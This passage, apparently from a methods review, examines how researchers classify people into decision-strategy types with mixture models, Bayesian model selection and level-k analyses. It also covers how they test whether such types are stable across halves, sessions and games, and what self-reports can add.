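The calculation also depends on an accurate error rate. If each person answers only one item and 34 per cent give B's answer, the group could contain 10 per cent B users if the error rate is 0.3, or no B users if it is 0.34. Two items per person can in principle separate these cases, because A users and B users are equally likely to give one answer of each kind, so researchers can estimate the error rate from how often people do this. But if a researcher takes 0.3 from an earlier study, and the rate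 in a new group made up only of A users is 0.34, the correction will wrongly estimate that about 8 per cent of the group are B users.

### Assigning people to the best rule

A researcher can assign each person to the type that fits them best, instead of averaging over the types, and estimate the other parameters given those assignments. El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, developed a procedure of this kind and compared it with a mixture model on the same data.

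The 257 participants were recruited from economics classes at four Californian colleges. They had to guess which of two cages an experimenter was drawing balls from. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The experimenter picked a cage in secret, then drew six balls from it, putting each one back before drawing the next. Participants knew the chance that it was cage A, which was one third, one half or two thirds. Each person made between 14 and 21 guesses.

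El-Gamal and Grether assumed that people choose cage A when the number of N's exceeds a cutoff, which may differ for each of the three known chances. With eight possible cutoffs for each chance, there are 512 rules. Someone who follows Bayes's rule, the correct way to combine the known chance with the draws, uses cutoffs of 4, 3 and 2. Someone who follows the "representativeness" rule ignores the known chance and always uses a cutoff of 3, since four N's look like cage A and three look like cage B. A conservative person gives the known chance too much weight and uses cutoffs of 5, 3 and 1.

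For every possible set of, say, three rules, the procedure assigns each person to the rule that he or she breaks least often, and then keeps the set with the fewest breaches overall. In terms of the mixture formula, it replaces the weighted sum in the brackets with the largest $L_k(i)$. These were the results for three rules:

| Rule | People assigned | Share of people assigned | Share in the mixture model |
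|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes's rule | 120 | 47% | 54% |
| Representativeness | 93 | 36% | 34% |
| Conservatism | 44 | 17% | 12% |

Assigning each person to one rule made the smallest group look larger than the mixture model did, as in the example with 90 A users and 10 B users. It also underestimates how often people make errors, because each person gets the rule that makes them look most consistent. In that example, it would put the error rate at 0.25 instead of 0.3. In El-Gamal and Grether's data the difference was small, about 14 per cent instead of 15.

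Few of the guesses help distinguish between the rules. Bayes's rule and representativeness predict different answers only when there are four N's and the chance of cage A is one third, or three N's and the chance is two thirds. El-Gamal and Grether counted 1,025 such guesses out of 4,520, or about four per person. Bayes's rule and conservatism predict different answers for 479 guesses, fewer than two per person. When they simulated people who followed Bayes's rule, their procedure classified about 15 per cent of them under one of the other two rules.

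They nevertheless considered the assignments clear. The mixture model with three rules scored 0.35 on a scale from 0, where everyone's type is certain, to 1, where all types are equally likely for everyone. They illustrate a similar score, 0.38, with a person whose probabilities for the three rules are 88, 10 and 2 per cent. Labelling that person with the most likely rule would be wrong about one time in eight. That is accurate enough for estimating the share of people who use each rule, but it is a weak basis for saying anything about Anna.

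The shares also depended on the incentives. El-Gamal and Grether randomly assigned people either to a group that could earn 10 dollars for a right answer or to a group that received a flat fee. In the mixture model, 61 per cent of the first group and 47 per cent of the second followed Bayes's rule. Random assignment should make the groups similar, so at least some of the "types" may be responses to the situation.

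#### Using the labels afterwards

Researchers often label people first and then ask whether the types differ in age, sex or diagnosis. Dvorak warns that noisy labels make these differences look smaller than they are. Suppose 30 per cent of patients and 10 per cent of healthy people use B. With five items and an error rate of 0.3, the researcher will label about 36.5 per cent of the patients and 23 per cent of the healthy people as B users, so a difference of 20 percentage points shrinks to about 13.5. Researchers can avoid this by letting the share of B users depend on diagnosis within the mixture model.

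### Two theories of risk in one population

Economists have used mixture models to test whether expected utility theory, prospect theory or both describe choices under risk. Harrison and Rutström (2008), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, gave 158 people 60 pairs of lotteries each, some with gains, some with losses and some with both. They analysed the 9,311 choices in which people expressed a preference. In the mixture model, expected utility had a share of 55 per cent (95 per cent interval 41 to 69 per cent) and prospect theory had 45 per cent.

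Allowing for two theories changed the estimates for each. When Harrison and Rutström fitted prospect theory to all the choices, they found little loss aversion (λ = 1.38) and almost no probability weighting (γ = 0.91). When they fitted it in a mixture with expected utility, λ was 5.78 and γ was 0.68. They regard this as support for prospect theory, since its parameters match its predictions once it no longer has to account for every choice. That may be right, but the interval for λ runs from 2.6 to 9.0, and a component that only has to account for the choices expected utility fits badly will tend towards extreme values, even if some of those choices are mistakes. Harrison, Humphrey and Verschoor found a similar change in field experiments in developing countries. Either theory alone implied that people were risk averse, but the mixture implied that those who followed expected utility were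 risk averse and those who followed prospect theory were risk seeking.

The 55 per cent is a share of choices, not of people. Harrison and Rutström applied the mixture to each choice separately so that the same person could follow expected utility on one problem and prospect theory on another. Their main estimate is therefore equally compatible with two distinct types and with a population in which everyone switches. Suppose Anna and Ben each answer four diagnostic items, strategies A and B are equally common, and the error rate is 0.1. If Anna always gives A's answer and Ben always gives B's, a mixture over choices assigns their answers a probability of 0.0039. It assigns the same probability if both of them alternate between A and B. A mixture over people assigns 0.108 to the first case and 0.00007 to the second.

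Harrison and Rutström also let the shares of the two theories depend on personal characteristics such as sex, age and grades, and calculated each person's probability of following expected utility. Many people had a very high probability of following it, while most of the others were more likely to follow prospect theory, but not certain to. If there were two distinct types, one might expect a second cluster of probabilities near 0. But two people with the same characteristics get the same probability in this model however differently they choose, so the missing cluster may only mean that these characteristics are poor predictors of type. In a study by Conte and colleagues that Harrison and Rutström cite, the theories also had roughly equal shares, but very few people were in between.

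### How many types?

Adding a type never worsens the fit, so the number of types needs a penalty, as the number of parameters does. El-Gamal and Grether's penalty increases with the number of rules and also covers the assignment of each person to a rule, because a larger set of rules is more likely to include one that fits a person's errors. Going from two rules to three raised the log-likelihood of their data by about 98 but the penalty by 111, of which 104 came from assigning 257 people among three rules instead of two. Two rules therefore scored better, with 162 people assigned to Bayes's rule and 95 to representativeness. The 44 conservatives in the table appear only if the researcher specifies three rules.

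Other methods estimate the number of types from the data, along with the rules. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004), in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, did this for people solving a difficult problem in which earlier decisions and chance both affected later decisions. They identified three types, including ones they called "Near Rational" and "Fatalist".

The criteria compare two types with three, so they don't test whether there are types at all. A population without types can look very much like a population with a few. Suppose people's probability of gambling, *p*, varies continuously between 0 and 1 with density 2(1 − *p*), so that values near 0 are the most common and higher values are steadily rarer. Each person makes three choices. In a second population, 64 per cent of people gamble with a probability of 0.155 and 36 per cent with a probability of 0.645.

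| Gambles taken out of 3 | Continuous population | Two types |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |

The agreement is exact, so even a million participants would not be enough to tell these populations apart. The distribution of counts from *n* choices per person depends only on the first *n* moments of the distribution of *p* (the averages of *p*, *p*², *p*³ and so on), and two types have three adjustable numbers, enough to match three moments. In general, *K* types can exactly reproduce the counts from any continuous distribution if each person makes at most 2*K* − 1 choices of the same kind, so three types are always enough for five choices each.

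The two populations are easier to tell apart when each person makes more choices. With 20 choices each, 5.6 per cent of the continuous population will take exactly eight gambles, compared with 0.9 per cent of the population with two types, because eight falls in the gap between the two types. A researcher who sees many people in the gap may well add a third type to account for them, and then a fourth. If the best number of types keeps growing as each person makes more choices, people probably differ by degree.

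To check directly whether two apparent types could come from continuous variation, researchers can fit a hierarchical model with a skewed distribution, simulate many populations from it, and count how often the mixture analysis finds two types. The usual likelihood-ratio test can't replace this check. If there is only one type, the second type's share is zero and its parameters can take any value, so the test statistic doesn't follow the chi-square distribution.

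### One model for the group, or one for each person?

Many studies, especially in neuroscience, compare a handful of models for each person to draw a conclusion about the group, without estimating a full mixture. The simplest way to do this is to multiply everyone's Bayes factors together. This method, called fixed-effects model selection, assumes that the same model is true for everybody.

Multiplying is efficient when that assumption holds, because many weak records add up to strong evidence, but otherwise a single person can decide the outcome. Suppose 19 people's data each favour model A by a Bayes factor of about 2.7 (*e*, or one unit on the natural log scale). The data from the twentieth, who perhaps pressed the same button throughout, favour model B by 25 units. The total is 19 − 25 = −6, so the group Bayes factor is about 400 to 1 for model B.

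Random-effects selection assumes instead that each person's model is drawn from a population in which the models have unknown frequencies, so different people can have different models. It is a mixture model in which the researcher first calculates each person's evidence for each model, averaged over the parameters, and then estimates only the frequencies. For the same 20 people, if every frequency is equally likely beforehand, the estimated frequency of model A is 86 per cent. Its exceedance probability, the probability that it is the more common model, is 99.6 per cent.

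An exceedance probability is easy to misread because it can be close to 1 for a model that describes barely half of the people. It can also be high by chance. Suppose we know for certain which strategy each of 50 people uses, and 31 use A and 19 use B. The exceedance probability of A is 0.95, but if the two strategies were equally common in the population, 12 per cent of such studies would still find a split at least this uneven in either direction.

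The protected exceedance probability corrects for this. It takes account of the probability $P_0$ that all *K* models are equally common:

$$PXP = (1 - P_0)\,XP + \frac{P_0}{K}$$

where *XP* is the uncorrected value. With 31 A users out of 50, $P_0$ is 0.58, and the result falls from 0.95 to 0.69. *A task-invariant prior explains trial-by-trial active avoidance behaviour* treats values above 0.95 as strong evidence for a model, but also counts anything above chance, which is 1 divided by the number of models, as some support. By that standard 0.69 would support A, although equal frequencies explain a 31 to 19 split slightly better than unequal ones do.

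#### Piray and the commentaries

In 2025 Piray proposed a general way to calculate the power of random-effects model selection, and concluded that roughly 60 to 80 per cent of computational modelling studies have too little power. Piray also argued that fixed-effects selection, which many studies still use, can produce extremely high rates of false positives, and proposed a new method of controlling them.

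A simple example illustrates the argument about fixed effects. Suppose models A and B are equally common, and each of 50 people's data favour the model that person uses by a Bayes factor of 20. The evidence cancels only if exactly 25 people use each model, which happens in 11 per cent of studies. In the other 89 per cent, at least two more people use one model than the other, so the group Bayes factor is 400 to 1 or more. Fixed-effects selection then reports overwhelming evidence for one model, although the two are equally common in the population.

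Power is harder to determine because it depends on how common the leading model really is. The table shows the chance that a study reaches a protected exceedance probability of 0.95 for that model, continuing the example in which every person's strategy is known for certain.

| True share of the more common model | 50 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | 18% |
| 70% | 57% | 88% |
| 80% | 97% | over 99% |

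Researchers who think a typical study has a 60 per cent majority will conclude that the field is badly underpowered, while those who expect 80 per cent will find that 50 people are plenty, at least for two models and clear records. This is essentially the objection in *Effect size assumptions in power analyses of computational modelling studies*, which credits Piray's work on false positives and fixed effects but finds that the article did too little to justify the size of majority it assumed. The figure of 60 to 80 per cent therefore does not follow from the analysis. The commentary claims only that nobody has shown how many of the studies lack power, not that they have enough.

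*Optimistic and pessimistic assumptions in Piray's power analysis for computational model selection* suggests that unrealistic assumptions may also affect the simulations Piray used to argue against fixed effects. They may have affected the size of the false-positive rate, but the basic problem with fixed effects doesn't depend on the details of those simulations, since the example with 50 people requires only that people differ and that each record is fairly clear.

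The model dilution described earlier affects these frequencies too. Under the usual flat prior, the estimated frequency of a model that *n* of *N* people certainly use is (*n* + 1)/(*N* + *K*), where *K* is the number of candidate models. If all 20 people in a study use A, its estimated frequency is 95 per cent with two candidates and 70 per cent with ten, even though the eight extra models describe nobody. The researcher must choose between leaving out models that might matter and accepting estimates that are too cautious. *Bayesian inference over model-spaces increases the accuracy of model comparison* describes this dilemma as especially serious when a study has many participants.

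### Five groups of learners

Charpentier, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning*, looked for types of people instead of picking one best model for everybody. They ran the same online task with 126 people and then with another 493. On each of 160 trials, a person watched another player choose a box to get an orange or a blue token, and then chose one of the two tokens to earn points. One token was more valuable at any time, and which one it was changed without warning. The other player knew which token was more valuable, so people could learn from that player's choices, from their own results, or from both.

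The researchers distinguished five groups. Some people learned from both their own results and the other player, relying on whichever source was more reliable at the time, which the paper calls arbitration. Others mixed the two sources in fixed proportions, learned only from their own results, or learned only from the other player. The rest did not learn and followed an irrelevant habit, such as preferring one side of the screen.

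The raw choices alone would not have shown this. On trials where the two sources pointed to different tokens, people followed the other player 51.5 per cent of the time in the first study and 49.3 per cent in the second, with a standard deviation across people of about 0.1 in both. If half the people used only their own results and half used only the other player's choices, with an error rate of 0.4, their true probabilities of following the other player would be 0.4 and 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. That error rate is plausible, since people picked the better token only about 60 per cent of the time. A population in which everyone mixed the two sources and leaned a little to one side or the other could have the same average and spread.

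Charpentier and colleagues therefore rely on the models, which use the order of events on every trial, and on checks of whether the groups differ in other ways. The groups differed in key features of behaviour and in questionnaire measures, particularly of autism traits and anxiety. The questionnaire differences are more convincing because the questionnaires are separate from the choices that defined the groups. Since noisy labels weaken such differences, the true ones may be larger.

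Neither check shows that the groups are distinct types. Four of the five can be placed on two scales, one for how much weight a person gives each source and one for how much that weight changes. Someone who learns only from their own results has a fixed mixture with all the weight on that source, and someone with a fixed mixture is an arbitrator whose weights never change. Only the people who didn't learn seem clearly different in kind. If anxiety varied smoothly along either scale, dividing the scale into groups would still produce groups that differ in anxiety. A researcher could test whether the groups could come from differences of degree by simulating people whose weights vary continuously and checking whether the classification returns the same five groups in similar proportions.

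### Does everyone show the effect in the same direction?

Sometimes the direction of an effect shows whether people differ in kind or by degree. After winning a gamble, some people may feel lucky and gamble more, while others may expect their luck to turn and gamble less. These may be two distinct ways of thinking about luck. If everyone instead gambles more after a win, but by different amounts, they differ by degree. Haaf and Rouder devised a test of whether everyone shows an effect in the same direction.

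We can't tell whether people fall into distinct types by counting those who show the opposite of the average effect. Suppose all 100 people in a study are 10 percentage points more likely to gamble after a win than after a loss, and each makes 20 choices after wins and 20 after losses. Each person's observed difference has a standard error of about 16 points, so roughly 26 people will appear to gamble less after a win, although nobody really does.

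The test compares models of the whole group. In the first, a win has no effect on anyone, and in the second, it has the same effect on everyone. The third, constrained model allows effects of different sizes, but all must be positive. The fourth, unconstrained model allows any size and direction. The Bayes factor for the constrained model over the unconstrained one is the posterior probability that everyone's effect is positive divided by the prior probability, both calculated under the unconstrained model.

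Suppose we study ten people and, before seeing the data, are as uncertain about the average effect as about each person's departure from it. The prior probability that all ten effects are positive is 1/11. If the data raise that probability to 0.55, the Bayes factor is about 6 in favour of all ten being positive. If one person gambles less after wins so consistently that the probability drops to 0.01, the Bayes factor is about 9 to 1 against. One strong reversal can therefore be decisive, even though a few weak ones in noisy records hardly change the result.

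The result concerns the direction of an effect, which is not quite the same as a strategy. People who use take-the-best and people who use equal weighting both choose an option more often when it has the most valid cue, so both groups pass the test despite using different procedures. People who use the same procedure can also show opposite effects. Under expected utility, Anna, with an *r* of 0.8, chooses 5 dollars for certain over an even chance of 10, while Ben, with an *r* of 1.2, chooses the gamble.

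## Does a fitted difference hold up in new choices and new situations?

If Anna and Ben really decide differently, the difference should show up again in choices that weren't used to find it. A researcher can look for it in the other half of the same record, in a later session, in predictions of new choices, or in a different task. These tests get harder in roughly that order, and a difference that passes one may fail the next.

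### Two halves of one record

A researcher can split each person's choices into two halves, find the best model for each half, and count the people for whom the same model wins both times. This count is hard to interpret without comparing it with chance. Suppose each half contains five diagnostic items and the error rate is 0.3, so that each half points to the wrong strategy 16.3 per cent of the time. A person's two halves then agree with a probability of 0.837² + 0.163² = 0.727, whichever strategy the person uses.

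| Population | Halves won by B | Same winner in both halves | Expected if winners were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses A | 16% | 73% | 73% |
| Half use A, half use B | 50% | 73% | 50% |

The last column is the sum of the squared shares, the same formula that gave the chance of a match in Peterson and colleagues' pairs. In the first population, random winners would also produce 73 per cent agreement, and the apparent B users are noise. In the second, 73 per cent is 23 percentage points above what random winners would produce. With 100 people in that population, random winners would agree for about 50, give or take five, so 73 would be convincing evidence of real differences.

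Passing this test shows that the winner depends on something about the person that lasted through the session. The test would have exposed the false strategy labels in Moshagen and Hilbig's simulation, where each label depended on which way a person happened to lean in 30 guesses. The lean in one half of the guesses doesn't predict the lean in the other, so the two labels would agree only about half the time, even though the Bayes factors looked strong.

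Each half contains only part of the data, so the agreement between halves understates the reliability of the full record. If scores correlate at *r* between halves, the usual estimate of the full record's reliability is 2*r*/(1 + *r*). The correlation of 0.22 in *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) becomes 0.36, which is still low.

How the researcher splits the record also matters. Comparing the first 30 choices with the last 30 mixes noise with learning and fatigue. Comparing odd with even trials removes most of the effect of learning and fatigue, but Anna's mood that afternoon still affects both halves, and in a learning task neighbouring choices depend on each other.

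### A second session

Testing people a week apart keeps their mood on one day from affecting both sets of choices. *Cognitive models of risky choice* (Glöckner and Pachur, 2012) describes a study in which people chose between lotteries in two sessions one week apart, and the researchers fitted cumulative prospect theory to each person's choices in each session. *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models* (Scheibehenne and Pachur, 2014), the comparison of hierarchical and separate fits discussed earlier, reports that the study had 64 participants and 138 problems per session, with outcomes from a loss of 1,000 euros to a gain of 1,200. Only 38 problems appeared in both sessions, so people could not reproduce their parameters just by remembering their answers.

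All the parameters correlated across the week, especially in a simple version of the theory. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Modeling*, Scheibehenne and Pachur (2013) call these correlations moderate. They found similar stability when they fitted the same data with a rival model in which attention shifts between an option's better and worse outcomes. People with extreme values in the first session tended to have them in the second too, so many of the extreme estimates reflected real differences between people, and shrinkage pulled them too far towards the average.

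The stability is easier to see in some parameters than others. In separate fits of the rival model, the parameter for how consistently a person chooses correlated at 0.74 between sessions, partly because a few people were far above everyone else both times. In prospect theory, this parameter and the exponent for money trade off strongly at the group level, with a correlation of −0.92 between their estimates. A higher exponent makes differences in value larger, and a lower consistency parameter cancels this out in the predicted choices. Both of a person's estimates can therefore change between sessions even if the person still chooses in the same way.

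*Measuring the Time Stability of Prospect Theory Preferences* (2012) proposes a way to measure stability that allows for the fact that very different parameter values can imply almost the same preferences. When 86 people were measured twice, a month apart, the estimates were very stable for the group as a whole, but a third of the people changed significantly.

Rank-dependent utility has a similar trade-off between *r* and γ. A person with *r* = 0.776 and γ = 0.6 finds an even chance of 15 dollars as good as 4.84 dollars for certain, and so does a person with *r* = 0.61 and no probability weighting. They also agree about even chances of any other prize. If most of the lotteries offer even chances, Anna's fitted values could move from one set to the other between sessions without any change in her preferences. Only lotteries with other odds, such as the long shot in the earlier example, would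 show whether her preferences had changed.

Stable group averages are not evidence that individuals' preferences are stable. Baucells and Villasís (2010), in *Stability of risk preferences and the reflection effect of prospect theory*, also measured people twice, using a model with random error, and found very similar overall patterns in the two sessions. The overall pattern would have been the same if Anna and Ben had swapped preferences between sessions.

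### Whose parameters predict best?

A correlation between sessions shows that people keep their order, but not that the estimates are good enough to use. For that, the researcher predicts Anna's new choices from her own earlier parameters and checks whether other parameters would have done better. The choice of rival matters a great deal. Take the group from the discussion of shrinkage, in which people's true probabilities of gambling have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. These are the typical errors in predicting one person's true probability:

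| Basis for the prediction | 20 choices per person | 100 choices per person |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own observed proportion | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| The group average | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Another person's observed proportion | 0.180 | 0.150 |

After 20 choices, Anna's own record predicts her much better than Ben's does, which shows that the two differ in a lasting way. But it still predicts her worse than the group average does. When a person's fitted parameters predict them better than someone else's do, that is evidence that individual differences exist. If they also predict better than the group's parameters, that is evidence that the researcher has measured those differences well enough to be useful. A researcher who reports only the comparison with other people's parameters may overrate parameters that predict poorly.

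In Glöckner and Pachur's study, prospect theory with individual parameters predicted people's choices better than prospect theory with the same fixed parameters for everyone. It also beat expected value and several simple heuristics. Glöckner and Pachur concluded that the parameters pick up stable individual differences. The correlations between sessions support this conclusion, but the comparison with fixed parameters is weaker evidence than it looks. The fixed values may describe this group poorly, and fitting would then improve the predictions even if all the participants were alike. Comparing individual parameters with the average of the group's own estimates is a stricter test.

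The new problems also came from the same sets as the old ones, with sums of similar size, whereas Wilcox's poor predictions from 100 choices were for lotteries over a new set of sums. Both results can hold, because individual parameters can help on more problems of the same kind and still be useless on slightly different ones.

### Other people's choices as rival models

Ben's actual choices, instead of his fitted parameters, can also be used to predict Anna's. If they predict her choices better than any strategy on the researcher's list does, then either the list lacks a strategy that the two of them share, or Anna's label is due to chance.

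Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games*, built a test on this idea. Each of their 88 subjects played 16 guessing games with changing partners and no feedback. In each game, both players guess a number within their own limits, and each earns more the closer their guess is to their own target times their partner's guess. Suppose Anna may guess from 300 to 900 and has a target of 1.3, while her partner may guess from 100 to 500 and has a target of 0.7.

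If Anna is a level-1 player, she assumes that her partner guesses at random, with an average of 300, so her best reply is 1.3 × 300 = 390. If she is at level 2, she assumes that her partner is at level 1. That partner would expect her to guess 600 on average and would guess 420, so her best reply is 546. If she is at level 3, she assumes a level-2 partner and guesses 355. In equilibrium, where each guess is the best reply to the other, she guesses 300.

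The types' guesses lie far apart, and each game had between 200 and 800 possible guesses. Of the 88 people, 43 matched one type's guess to within half a point in at least seven of the games, which could hardly happen by chance. Sixteen observations were therefore enough to identify many people's types with little doubt.

The other 45 subjects' types were less clear. Costa-Gomes and Crawford first assigned everyone to one of seven types by maximum likelihood. Besides the types above, these included D1 and D2, which rule out one or two rounds of guesses that could never be a good choice and then assume that the partner picks at random from the rest. The seventh type, Sophisticated, responds to how the subjects actually guessed.

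They then turned every subject's 16 guesses into a "pseudotype", which predicts that other people will make the same guesses. Like the real types, a pseudotype allows for errors. A person makes exactly the predicted guess with some probability, and otherwise is less likely to make a guess the more costly it is. This gave each subject 87 new alternatives to his or her original type, one from each other subject.

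Two or more people form a cluster if their guesses are similar enough and they fit each other's guesses better than their assigned types do. A cluster suggests a type missing from the list. If a person's assigned type does no better against the pseudotypes than an irrelevant type would, the assignment is probably an accident. When the assigned type is irrelevant, each pseudotype has the same chance as the seven other candidates of fitting best, about one in eight. About 11 of the 87 pseudotypes would then fit better than the assigned type, so Costa-Gomes and Crawford rejected any type that 12 or more pseudotypes beat.

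| Type | Clear from guesses alone | Maximum likelihood | After the pseudotype test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20 | 43 | 27 |
| Level 2 | 12 | 20 | 17 |
| Level 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| D1 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Equilibrium | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Unclassified | 45 | 0 | 30 |

The test found 11 people in five clusters and rejected the types assigned to 15 others. Four more people were unclassified because no type fitted their guesses better than random guessing did. Since no cluster had more than three members, Costa-Gomes and Crawford concluded that no common type was missing. Levels 1 and 2 and equilibrium remained, but almost no one was still classified as D1, level 3 or Sophisticated. The test therefore reduced the number of types the evidence supports from six to about three.

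The test is better at revealing accidental labels than at confirming the labels that pass. If an irrelevant type and the pseudotypes compete on equal terms, as the test assumes, an average of 11 pseudotypes beat the irrelevant type. But the number varies widely and reaches the 12 needed to reject a label only about 37 per cent of the time, so an accidental label would usually pass. Consistent with this, the comparison with pseudotypes identified six of the ten people whose guesses were no better than random under their assigned types. Of the 58 people who kept their labels, 35 had been clear from the start, and the labels of the other 23 deserve some doubt.

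Clusters are also hard to find if people make mistakes. If two people share a rule that the model omits, and each follows it exactly in half of the games, both will follow it in only about four games out of 16. A rule that only one person uses cannot produce a cluster, as Costa-Gomes and Crawford acknowledge.

### The same person in a different game

Levels of reasoning are supposed to describe how far a person thinks through what others will do. If they do, a person's level in one game should help predict their level in another. *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2014 working paper, published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 2015) tested this with 116 students.

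Each student played six guessing games like those above and four "undercutting" games. In the first undercutting game, both players pick a number from 1 to 7. A player wins 10 dollars from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or lower. A level 1 player expects a random partner and so picks 4. Level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and the equilibrium is 1, so a single choice can suggest a player's level.

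Georganas and colleagues then measured how often a person had the same level in two games and compared this with the rate expected if levels were drawn at random.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Two undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% |
| Two guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% |
| All undercutting games with all guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% |

People's levels persisted well from one undercutting game to the next, barely persisted between guessing games, and did not carry over from one family to the other. Even the order of two people did not carry over. Of all possible pairs of students, 25.0 per cent reversed their order between the two families and 22.7 per cent kept it. (The rest had the same level in at least one family.)

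Noise alone does not seem to explain the low agreement between the two families of games. It must play some part, because a person's level in a single guessing game rests on one guess, and erratic guessers tend to be labelled level 1, whose predictions are spread more widely than those of the higher levels. But suppose each game reveals a person's true level with some probability and otherwise gives a random one. The figures within each family then imply a probability of about 0.65 for an undercutting game and 0.23 for a guessing game. If the true level were the same in both families, the levels from one game of each should agree about 40 per cent of the time, and estimates from several games should agree more often. The observed rate of 27 per cent is about three standard errors below 40 per cent.

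Georganas and colleagues think that some situations trigger level-k reasoning and others do not. Their instructions were shorter than Costa-Gomes and Crawford's, and they did not first test whether students could work out a best reply. Only 14 per cent of the students' guesses matched a type exactly, compared with 49 per cent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data, where people also kept the same level across games more often (41.9 per cent). If Georganas and colleagues are right, a level describes a person only in a particular setting, although the word "sophistication" suggests a more general trait.

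Strategic behaviour appears more persistent in other studies that Georganas and colleagues cite. In an experiment by Chong and colleagues with 22 games of one kind, people's average level in the first half explained 37 per cent of the variance in the second half, although levels rose with practice. De Sousa and colleagues found that people who ignored strategy in ten rounds of one guessing game were more likely to ignore it in a different game. A coarse distinction between people who think about their opponents and people who don't may carry over to new games better than an exact level does.

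But some claims of stability are based on lenient standards. Stahl and Wilson estimated people's types from nine games and called a person stable if the same type had a probability of at least 15 per cent in three other games. By that standard, 35 of 48 people were stable, but a person could pass even if another type was more than five times as probable.

### Evidence other than choices

A classification based on people's choices can also predict other behaviour, such as how long they take or what they look at. Costa-Gomes and Crawford hid the limits and targets in boxes that subjects had to open with the mouse. Level-1 players need only their partner's limits and their own target, while level-2 players also need their partner's target and their own limits. The order in which people opened the boxes therefore gives a second estimate of their type.

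The types estimated from people's guesses and from their searches agree only loosely. Of the 43 people whose types were clear from their guesses, 35 also had search records. For 16 of these 35 (46 per cent), the type that best fitted the searches alone matched the type from the guesses, compared with about 30 per cent expected by chance given the frequencies of the types. For several people, the searches fitted two or more types equally well. Since the guesses of these 35 leave little doubt about their types, the mismatches are due more to how poorly searches separate the types than to the people themselves. A researcher with weaker choice data could easily read the same mismatches as evidence against the classification.

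Pachur et al. (2018), in *Prospect theory reflects selective allocation of attention*, asked a similar question about parameters, using the same hidden-box technique to record which parts of a lottery people looked at. Pachur (2019) gives correlations of 0.22, 0.24 and 0.35 between measures of attention and the parameters of prospect theory. The largest corresponds to about 12 per cent of the variance. Parameters that had fitted only noise would not correlate with attention, so these parameters capture some real differences between people. But the correlations are too weak to work out one person's loss aversion from where he or she looked.

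Interventions are a harder test still, because the model has to predict how a person will change. Georganas and colleagues had students play every game against a random opponent, against the student who had scored highest on a set of quizzes, and against the one who had scored lowest. Some students changed their choices against the top scorer, but neither their estimated levels nor the quizzes, which included tests of intelligence and memory, predicted which ones would.

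### Stable differences that are not strategies

Suppose Anna and Ben pass every check up to and including a second session, with Anna always classified as using take-the-best and Ben as using equal weighting. Both may still be adding up weighted cues, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 for Anna and 1, 1 and 1 for Ben, which mimic those two strategies. Each will keep the same label as long as their weights stay the same. A retest can show that the difference between them lasts, but not whether they differ in strategy or only in weights, because either can be stable.

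New situations can distinguish the two accounts when repeated choices cannot. The researcher could teach Anna a fourth cue that ranks between her first and second. If she adds up weights and gives the new cue a weight of 3, an option with the new cue and the second cue scores 5 and beats an option with only the first cue, which scores 4. A person who uses take-the-best would still pick the option with the first cue. The test would not distinguish the accounts if Anna gave the new cue a weight below 2, so the researcher would want to teach her several such cues.

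Stable differences in how noisily people choose can also make wrong labels repeat across sessions. Monroe found that expected-utility users look like rank-dependent ones more often when their choices are noisier. Suppose nobody in a study uses rank-dependent utility, but half the people are erratic and get that label 30 per cent of the time, while the other half are consistent and get it 5 per cent of the time. About 4.6 per cent of people will get the label in both of two sessions, against the 3.1 per cent expected if labels in the two sessions were unrelated. Researchers with a large sample would detect that excess and could report a small, stable group of rank-dependent people that does not exist. Comparing people with similar error rates would remove most of the excess.

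### Why a real difference can fail

In the mixed population at the start of this section, half the people used A, half used B and nobody switched, yet 27 per cent had a different winner in the second half of their choices than in the first. Failing a retest is therefore weak evidence against a difference when each person has made few choices. To work out how much agreement to expect, the researcher can simulate people who never change, with the same number of choices and the same error rates, and compare the real agreement with the simulated agreement instead of with 100 per cent.

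People also change how they reason from one situation to another. *Cost of Reasoning and Strategic Sophistication* reports an experiment that varied how mentally taxing a game was to reason about and what people believed about their opponents. Levels of reasoning shifted systematically with these conditions, mostly as a theory of costly reasoning predicts for the more capable players. A retest scored on the assumption that each person's level stays the same would count those shifts as failures, although a model that includes the cost of reasoning could have predicted many of them.

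To separate noise from change, the researcher can split each session into halves, mixing early and late trials in each half. Two halves of the same session then differ only by noise, while halves from different sessions differ by noise and by whatever changed in between. If the halves correlate at 0.6 both within and across sessions, the people have not changed, and only noise keeps the correlation below 1. If the correlation is 0.6 within a session and 0.2 across sessions, dividing 0.2 by 0.6 gives 0.33, an estimate of how strongly people's true values correlate between the two dates. In that case Anna and Ben did differ on the first day, but the difference does little to predict how they will choose on the second.

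## What can people's own reports of their strategies add?

People who differ consistently from one session to the next may still differ in their weights and not in their strategy. When Anna's weights produce the same choices as take-the-best, the researcher can teach her a new cue or ask her how she decided.

A self-report, a person's own account of how they made their choices, is valuable because the researcher has not used it to fit the models. Chance can make take-the-best the best-fitting model for someone's choices, but it gives them no reason to say that they looked at only one cue. If the fit and the report agree and their errors are independent, together they are stronger evidence than either alone.

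This argument holds only if Anna knows something about how she decided and didn't work it out afterwards from the same choices the model was fitted to. Psychologists have disagreed about both conditions for decades.

### The case against asking

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

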